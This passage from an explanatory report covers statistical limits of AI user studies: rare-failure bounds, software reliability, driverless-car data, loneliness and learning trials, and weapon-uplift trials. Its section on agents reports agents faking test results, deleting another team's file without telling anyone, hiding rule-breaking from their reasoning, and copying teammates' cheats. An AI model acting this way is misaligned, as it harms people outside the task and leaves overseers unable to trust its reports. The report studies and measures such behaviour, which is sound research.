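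where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 human results are worth about 400, so 10,000 simulated runs replace only about 100 human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to automated graders, advises against using them if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. In small studies even the weighting can backfire, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few human results, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out.

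The correction also depends on who takes part and which tasks they get. The developer should choose the paired tasks at random, since a correction from easy tasks may be wrong for hard ones. If all the participants speak Standard American English, the corrected estimate may be too high for AAVE speakers. Corrections can partly carry over to new groups. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' average error on each survey question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five others. This reduced the mean error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but that is still larger than many of the differences between systems that developers want to measure.

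## How rare a failure can a user study detect?

A few hundred people are enough to estimate a success rate of 68% to within about five percentage points, but the failures that matter most for safety are usually much rarer. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a study with 1,298 participants (the size of the Oxford trial) who each have one conversation has only a 12% chance of including any dangerous advice. Most studies of that size would therefore find none, and the developer would have to decide how strongly that result suggests the chatbot is safe.

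### The rule of three

If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ uses all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. For 1,298 uses without a failure, the bound is 0.23%. At that rate, a chatbot would fail about 2,300 times in a million uses. If the study had found one failure, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$, or 0.37%.

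The bound is a worst case, so it is higher than a best guess would be. If the developer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the expected rate after $n$ clean uses is $1/(n+2)$. For 1,298 clean uses, that is about 770 failures per million, a third of the bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. They recommend using whatever is already known about the risk. Suppose a developer expects one failure in 10,000 uses, as confidently as if it had already seen 10,000 uses with one failure. The 1,298 clean uses would then lower its estimate from 100 failures per million to about 89. Nearly all of its confidence would come from the earlier evidence, so that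 evidence needs to be good.

The rule also assumes that researchers notice every failure. If they rely on participants to report bad advice, and participants recognise only a quarter of it, the bound rises to 0.92%. The bound applies only to the kinds of situations that the study included. The Oxford trial used only ten medical scenarios, so even if it had found no failures, it would have provided little evidence about other scenarios.

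### Twenty messages from one person

Researchers can collect more data without recruiting more people by asking each participant to send many messages, but those messages are not independent. A person tends to describe the same illness in the same style, so a chatbot that misunderstands one of her messages will probably misunderstand others. The within-person correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly each person's failures cluster. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.2 means that if one of a person's messages leads to a failure, each of her other messages has about a 20% chance of doing so too.

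If $N$ people send $m$ messages each, the equivalent number of independent messages is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 people, 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of messages is 20,000/4.8, or about 4,200. If none of the messages led to a failure, the upper bound would be about 0.07%, instead of the 0.015% for 20,000 independent messages. Longer conversations would lower the bound only slightly, because the effective number for 1,000 people cannot exceed 1,000/0.2 = 5,000, however many messages they send. Recruiting another 1,000 people would double the effective number.

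Statisticians use this formula for averages, so it is only a rough guide when a study finds no failures. The exact answer depends on how the failures cluster. For example, if the chatbot fails only a small group of people, on one in five of their messages, the 1,000 participants give as much information as about 4,900 independent messages.

### Comparing two versions

A developer often wants to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people required in each group is approximately

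$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 people in each group. At the Oxford trial's rate of £2.25 per person, the participants alone would cost about £106,000. Detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% would take ten times as many people.

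Smaller studies can easily mislead. With 650 people in each group, the researchers should expect 1.3 failures with the old version and 0.65 with the new one. In nearly half of such studies, the old version would show no more failures than the new one, even though it fails twice as often.

### Software that has to work for a billion hours

Engineers studied this problem long before chatbots, for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For an observer with no other information about it, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

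$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who knew nothing about its reliability beforehand can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds that a program will last a billion hours, the same observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. If the same formula is applied to conversations, 1,298 conversations without a failure leave a 0.13% chance that the next million will all be free of failures.

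Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because testing finds the common faults first and the rest take ever longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, making the program run 3.6 times as long between failures took almost 12 times as much testing. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

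Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see a very rare failure in testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

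Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they normally run. Chatbots partly fit this description, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But the developer must also check each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The conversations would also need simulated users, because real people can't type fast enough. A chatbot doesn't have to meet aviation standards, but showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses still takes 300,000 uses without a failure.

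Another approach is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A chatbot company could add a separate filter that shows the emergency number whenever a message mentions certain symptoms. If the chatbot and the filter each independently missed 1% of emergencies, both would miss only one in 10,000. But experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The company would therefore have to measure how often the chatbot and filter fail together, which is again a rare event.

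### Driverless cars before and after release

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the US, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show with 80% power that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

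By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, or about three of these more serious crashes instead of 58. Three could be a lucky result, but a number that low would be unlikely if the expected number for Waymo's cars were above about nine.

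The main uncertainty is the figure for human drivers, since many crashes never appear in police records. Waymo adjusts for this when comparing all injury crashes, but not when comparing serious-injury crashes. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

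So the field data are fairly conclusive about injuries, at least for these cities, but weaker on deaths, which Waymo's comparison combines with serious injuries. At the human rate from 2013, about three people would have died over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. After a single death, the cars would need to have driven about 435 million miles to meet it.

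The comparison also covers only surface streets, so its more than 250 million miles could not show how the cars would handle a construction zone on a freeway. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

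No developer could have collected this evidence with a small test fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the roads. Passengers and other road users therefore bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. If the cars had been more dangerous than human drivers, people would have been injured before anyone could prove it.

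Chatbots quickly reach millions of conversations, but their failures are harder to count than a self-driving car's crashes. Waymo's cars record crashes with their sensors, and the company must report them to a federal regulator. A chatbot company usually doesn't find out what happened to a user after its chatbot told them to stay at home rather than seek medical care.

### When an update resets the count

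Waymo's 271 million miles almost certainly span many versions of its software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update and every change in the cars' operating environment potentially invalidates previous experience. Littlewood and Strigini explain why a software update can do this. An attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without failure.

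Suppose a chatbot completes 1.3 million conversations in a year without a known failure. If the model stayed the same all year, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.3 per million conversations. If the company updated the model every two weeks and counts only those with the current version, it has 50,000 conversations and the bound rises to 60 per million.

Discarding all the evidence from before an update is too pessimistic when the change is small, such as a corrected phone number. But it is hard to tell how much of that evidence still applies. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and small changes to a language model's training can alter its behaviour in many situations. For example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering. A study done before the update would have provided good evidence only about the previous version,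 which users could no longer get.

### Eight successes in a row

Even a model that nobody has updated can answer the same request differently each time. Testers measure this aspect of system reliability by giving an AI agent the same task repeatedly and asking how often all $k$ attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. This is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, with $k = 8$. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds, which would be above 99.99% here. Pass@k is useful if a programmer can generate eight solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds, because every customer needs the first attempt to work.

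An average success rate does not determine how consistent an agent is. Consider two agents that both average 90%:

| Agent | Success on a single attempt | Success on all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Users can learn to avoid the tasks that agent B always fails, but agent A can fail at any time. A person who tries one task once has a 90% chance of success with either agent and can't tell them apart. Someone who gives agent A the same task every day for eight days has a 57% chance of seeing it fail at least once, so ratings collected after a single session tend to be too favourable.

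To separate the two agents, testers have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the usual estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. Testers then average it over the tasks. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for eight in a row is 9/45 = 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but this shortcut is on average too high when there are few attempts. A single task with ten attempts still gives a very noisy estimate, so testers need many tasks.

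A user study can reveal some inconsistency in a model's answers if many people attempt the same task. But people word their requests differently, as the two people with the headache did in the Oxford trial, so researchers can't tell whether the wording or the model's randomness caused a difference. They can isolate the effect of randomness by submitting one person's exact message many times.

### Finding failures without waiting for them

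Small user studies are still useful for finding common faults, even though they are poor at showing that a system is safe. If a chatbot's instructions confuse one person in 20, a study with 60 people has a 95% chance of including at least one confused person, and a developer can fix the instructions the same week.

Researchers can also record near misses, which are more frequent than harm. For example, a chatbot might tell a person with chest pain to wait, and she calls an ambulance anyway. Each near miss identifies a fault to fix, but near misses can be used to estimate how often people come to harm only if the ratio between the two is stable. Waymo's figures show how wrong an estimate based on less serious events can be. In the benchmark for human drivers, there are about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, so this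 ratio would predict about ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number. For another system, the same method could just as easily underestimate serious harm.

Developers can study rare dangerous situations by creating them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency and the chatbot misses 5% of emergencies, so one conversation in 20,000 includes a missed emergency. An ordinary user study would need about 60,000 people for a 95% chance of observing at least one miss. If every test case were an emergency, 60 cases would give the same chance. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend supplementing test drives with scenario tests, simulations and accelerated testing, although they expect some uncertainty about safety to remain.

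The drawback is that a targeted test no longer estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use. For that, the developer has to multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by how common the situation is:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

A test made up entirely of emergencies can't show how common emergencies are, and its 5% miss rate may not apply to real ones. To find more faults, testers tend to choose cases they expect the chatbot to get wrong, which makes the miss rate higher than it would be among the emergencies that users bring.

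## Which harms does a single session with users miss?

Larger samples and harder test cases help researchers find rare failures that can happen during a study. A single session would miss other harms, however many people took part. If a million people each used an AI assistant for 20 minutes and then rated it, none would have used it long enough to lose touch with a friend or forget how to write a letter. If the assistant damaged somebody else's files, the participants might never find out. And no ethics committee would let researchers ask participants to build a weapon with its help.

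| Why one session misses the harm | Example | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| It builds up slowly | loneliness, loss of skill | trials that last weeks or months, and population data for effects over years |
| It falls on other people | an agent deletes a file that another team needs | studies that follow those people, system logs, population data |
| The user can't observe it | an agent fakes a test result | technical tests |
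| Ethics forbids exposing participants to it | help with making a weapon, bad advice to a suicidal person | trials with a safe substitute task, technical tests, population data |

Some harms belong in several rows. A biological attack, for example, would mostly hurt people who had never used the AI, and researchers can't stage one.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers could study slow effects by giving an AI assistant to people who don't already use one and following them for months, but such people are becoming hard to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took assistants away instead, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked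 participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Few participants used AI mainly for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This is a small effect, about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). In daily reports, the difference in time spent socialising was not significant overall, but it grew over the two weeks. Working time, emotional state and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

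Two weeks after the experiment, when everybody could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first difference and 0.03 to 0.30 for the later one. The effect seems to have lasted, but there is no good evidence that it grew.

Participants' comments suggest a mechanism. About 8% of the comments from the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from an AI, and some participants asked relatives for recipes. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to rate the session badly, and her rating wouldn't show that she would otherwise have called her mother. Most people also wouldn't notice such a small change in themselves. Even a survey of all 625 people on the last day would probably have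 missed it, since the difference between the groups would have had a standard error of 0.08. Zhao and colleagues could detect it because they questioned the same people repeatedly and compared their answers with their own starting levels.

Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have reported less loneliness because they expected a break from AI to do them good. The one-day group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because 14 days is obviously the bigger change. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after a statistical correction for dropout, but such a correction can't account for unmeasured differences. The study also excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most dependent users.

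The lasting effect is hard to explain too. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

### Conversations that feel good at the time

A trial of personal conversations with AI shows more directly how ratings from a single session can mislead. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial followed more than 12,000 people and that the conversations themselves could leave people feeling good. A developer who only asked for a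 rating after each conversation would therefore have missed these harms.

A smaller trial found that a chatbot neither increased nor reduced loneliness. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Students who texted another student became less lonely, PsyPost reports, while those who texted the chatbot ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal. Although the chatbot didn't make students less lonely over the two weeks, it reduced negative moods right after texting about as much as the human partner did. This immediate relief may explain why *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as contact with a person.

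There is less evidence about emotional dependence. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. Fortune (2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, such as text or voice, but not the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more.

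*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. A year is long enough to see which change came first, but without random assignment, a third cause, such as a divorce, could still explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

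Longer trials also raise an ethical problem. Fréget and colleagues could justify their trial because companies promote AI as a remedy for loneliness and nobody knew whether it worked. Now that they have found an increase in depressive feelings, assigning depressed teenagers to the same daily conversations would be hard to justify. A trial that takes AI away is easier to defend because it removes a suspected harm, but it could remove support that participants depend on.

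Trials of this size are also far too small to study the most serious outcomes, such as suicide. Researchers need population data instead, such as health records linked to people's chatbot use. Usage records alone are not enough. OpenAI's automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which accompanied the 2025 trial, could show how often people have emotional conversations with a chatbot, but not how they would have fared without it.

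### Practising with AI and working without it

People who lose a skill because of AI may perform better while they are using it. To detect the loss, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who used a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on math practice problems than a control group without AI. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than the control group. A second version of the chatbot gave hints rather than answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the control group.

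If the study had ended with the practice session, both products would have looked successful, even though one was harmful. The null result for the second version also shows that the way a product works can prevent most of the loss. But the experiment measured how much students learned, not whether adults lose skills they already have. On that question, Petrova (2026), in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation*, describes a small study that linked heavy reliance on ChatGPT to weaker memory and less critical thinking. This is weak evidence of skill loss, because people who already find thinking or remembering hard may be more likely to rely on ChatGPT.

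### Uplift trials with a safe substitute

One of the most serious worries about AI is that it could help someone with little training to make a weapon. The victims would be other people, so the user's satisfaction is irrelevant. Researchers study this risk with uplift trials. They randomly give or deny people access to an AI, let both groups use the ordinary internet, and have everyone attempt a proxy task, which is safe but requires some of the same skills. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

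$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the paper reports four successes with AI and three without, but its description of the individual attempts shows only two successes without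 AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, reports a larger laboratory trial that found no uplift on its main measure. Of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the core series of tasks. For a typical single task, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have somewhat reduced success on such a task or more than doubled it.

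Trials that ask people to write a plan have more often found uplift. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, Anthropic's 2025 trials, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, gave ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only the Opus 4 ratio was statistically significant. An earlier Anthropic report gave a significant ratio of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not publish the sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge whether chance explains the difference between 2.1 and 1.5.

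*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of an unreleased model at Amazon. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with or without the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The model's own instructions sometimes received ratings equivalent to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons.

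### Why positive and null results are both hard to read

Proxy tasks can overstate or understate the danger. A trial that finds uplift in planning may overstate it, because laboratory work also depends on practical skill, and a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. A laboratory task that is safe enough for beginners may be so easy that most people succeed without AI, which leaves little room to detect uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their own task had this problem, partly because they helped participants who got stuck.

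Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released stronger models by the time the Los Alamos results appeared in December 2025. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one. A positive result for a model without its safety filters may not apply to the public version, and Gupta and colleagues state that their results do not describe a deployed product.

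Even a large effect can require many participants to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The number of people needed depends heavily on what share succeed without AI. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 470 people in each group if the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, but only about a dozen if it rises from 15% to 75%.

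The ratio has other weaknesses. If 40% of people succeed without AI, it can't exceed 2.5, even if everybody succeeds with AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small trial, everyone in the control group could easily fail by chance. It is therefore better to report both success rates along with the ratio.

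Vaccaro and colleagues' most useful proposal is that a developer should treat a null result as evidence of safety only after showing that the uplift is below a limit fixed in advance. The Active Site estimate for a typical task would pass with a limit of 5 but fail with a limit of 2, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. The developer would have to defend its choice of limit, which is a better subject for debate than whether a result is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to test the AI working alone, to find out whether participants contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

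Their proposals for proxies and new models are less convincing. They suggest accepting a proxy if uplift on it correlates with uplift on the real task at 0.25 or more, but a correlation of 0.25 would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. The correlation also can't be checked for the most dangerous tasks, because nobody can measure uplift on them. They also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, but their review contains only nine numerical ratios, from several tasks, and benchmarks have poorly predicted how people do with chatbots on medical and school questions.

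Under Gupta and colleagues' framework, a developer must decide before the trial who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are serious enough to include and how much improvement is material. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. The scenarios had to involve at least 100 casualties. These rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. They also distinguish a model that gives expert-level instructions from one that measurably improves what people can do, whereas a test that only graded the model's answers could have suggested a risk for every kind of weapon.

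The study also measured whether the model helped people improve an existing plan. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come from the extra day of work rather than the model. Another group revising its plans with only a search engine would have shown how much the extra day helped.

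### Agents that cheat out of sight

Users can read a chatbot's answer, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and its user often sees only the result. This gives the agent an opportunity for reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that faulty code passes, and a user who sees only that the tests passed might give the agent a high rating.

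The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but a gap of 62 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Rates in ordinary use may be higher or lower, depending on how often real tasks offer similar shortcuts.

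In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The other team would discover the loss later and might never connect it with the agent. The user got the space they asked for, so a satisfaction survey would count the session as a success. An agent that cheats might even score higher than an honest one, because it appears to finish tasks that the honest one reports as unfinished.

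A user who questioned the agent about what it did, or read its reasoning, would still miss many cases of rule-breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). When the testers asked about this afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

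Technical tests can find more of these harms because testers control the environment and can search a full record of the agent's actions. They can give the agent the chance to take a shortcut and check whether it does. They can also run its code on tests it has never seen, which a fake solution will usually fail. NIST used software to find suspicious runs and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but it warns that the software may have missed others. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests were acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the discovery began when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and an ordinary user doesn't monitor network traffic.

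Some of this behaviour appears only when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and no human users. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A study in which each person works with one agent could miss this completely.

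Reports from ordinary users cover far more situations than any test, but they mostly contain what people noticed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. About 17% involve destructive actions such as deleting data, while 1.2% involve tampering with tests and 0.4% hidden backdoors. Tampering may be that much rarer, or users may be much less likely to discover it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both deception and overstepping the task. The list shows that such incidents happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents were given or how many cases went undiscovered.

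People can still help researchers measure how much cheating goes unnoticed. Researchers could give participants finished work that contains known cheats and count how many they find before accepting it. If the technical test shows that an agent cheats on 8% of tasks, and the user study shows that people notice a quarter of those cases, then 6% of tasks end with an unnoticed cheat. Participants would need to work under ordinary conditions and without warning, because people who know the work contains cheats will look harder than usual.

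## How far do study results carry over to real use?

A study can accurately measure how its participants use an AI and still be a poor guide to how people use it at work. A finding's external validity is how far it holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. A typical user study of AI differs from ordinary use in several ways, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

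### Which way the results lean

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance recruited laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In 45% of the studies, the tasks were not relevant to the participants' expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) mentions participants who decide on college admissions without having that role in real life, and warns that people without a stake or experience in a task put in less effort. Checking advice takes effort, so these studies probably overstate how often a professional would follow wrong advice.

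Low stakes also increase over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer probably doesn't reproduce the stakes a doctor faces.

People tend to be more careful when they know somebody is watching, which could hide over-reliance. Being watched and the excitement of trying a new tool can also make an AI look more useful than it is, because a one-hour study ends before either effect wears off.

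About seven of the 22 experiments faked the AI's output, which lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong. They need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, but people who see an AI fail in every third case will become suspicious of it. People may stop checking an AI that fails once in 200 cases, so experiments with faked output may understate over-reliance on a product that rarely fails.

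Forcing people to use a tool can bias results either way. A study that shows advice on every case includes people who would never have opened the tool, so it overstates the tool's effect on the average employee. But people who can choose when to ask may do so when help is most useful, in which case a forced-use study understates the benefit per use. Invented scenarios can also bias results either way. Participants in the Oxford trial had all the symptoms in writing, which a real patient doesn't, but a real patient can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts.

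These biases do not necessarily cancel out, even when a study compares two versions of a system. Participants who skim, for example, may never notice that one version gives better explanations. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that an experiment's design changes how readily people follow an algorithm. When they simulated other designs with data from an existing experiment, the estimated average effect changed. Researchers can test some of these design effects directly, for instance by randomly assigning participants to earn either 10 cents or £5 per correct answer.

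### Being offered an AI, using it, and having practice with it

Even a perfectly realistic study can estimate the wrong effect. The estimand is the effect a study is designed to estimate, defined by what is tested, on whom, compared with what and over what period. For example, "the effect of the chatbot" could mean the effect of being offered it, of using it, or of using it after months of practice.

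Suppose a clinic offers a symptom chatbot to 500 randomly chosen patients and not to 500 others. Of those with the offer, 60% use the chatbot. In the end, 56% of the first group and 50% of the second choose the right level of care, so the effect of the offer is 6 percentage points. If the offer makes no difference to patients who ignore it, the whole effect comes from those who use the chatbot because of the offer, and the effect on them is

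$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{Y_{\text{offer}} - Y_{\text{control}}}{U_{\text{offer}} - U_{\text{control}}} = \frac{56\% - 50\%}{60\% - 0\%} = 10 \text{ points}$$

where $Y$ is the share of patients who choose correctly and $U$ is the share who use the chatbot. If 10% of the control group had found the same chatbot on their own, the effect of use would be 6/0.5 = 12 points. Comparing users with non-users inside the first group would be simpler but misleading, because people who try a chatbot probably differ from those who don't.

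A clinic deciding whether to pay for the chatbot needs to know the effect of offering it to patients, including those who ignore it, while a patient deciding whether to use it cares about the effect of using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the effect of the offer as the main result and the effect of use as a check.

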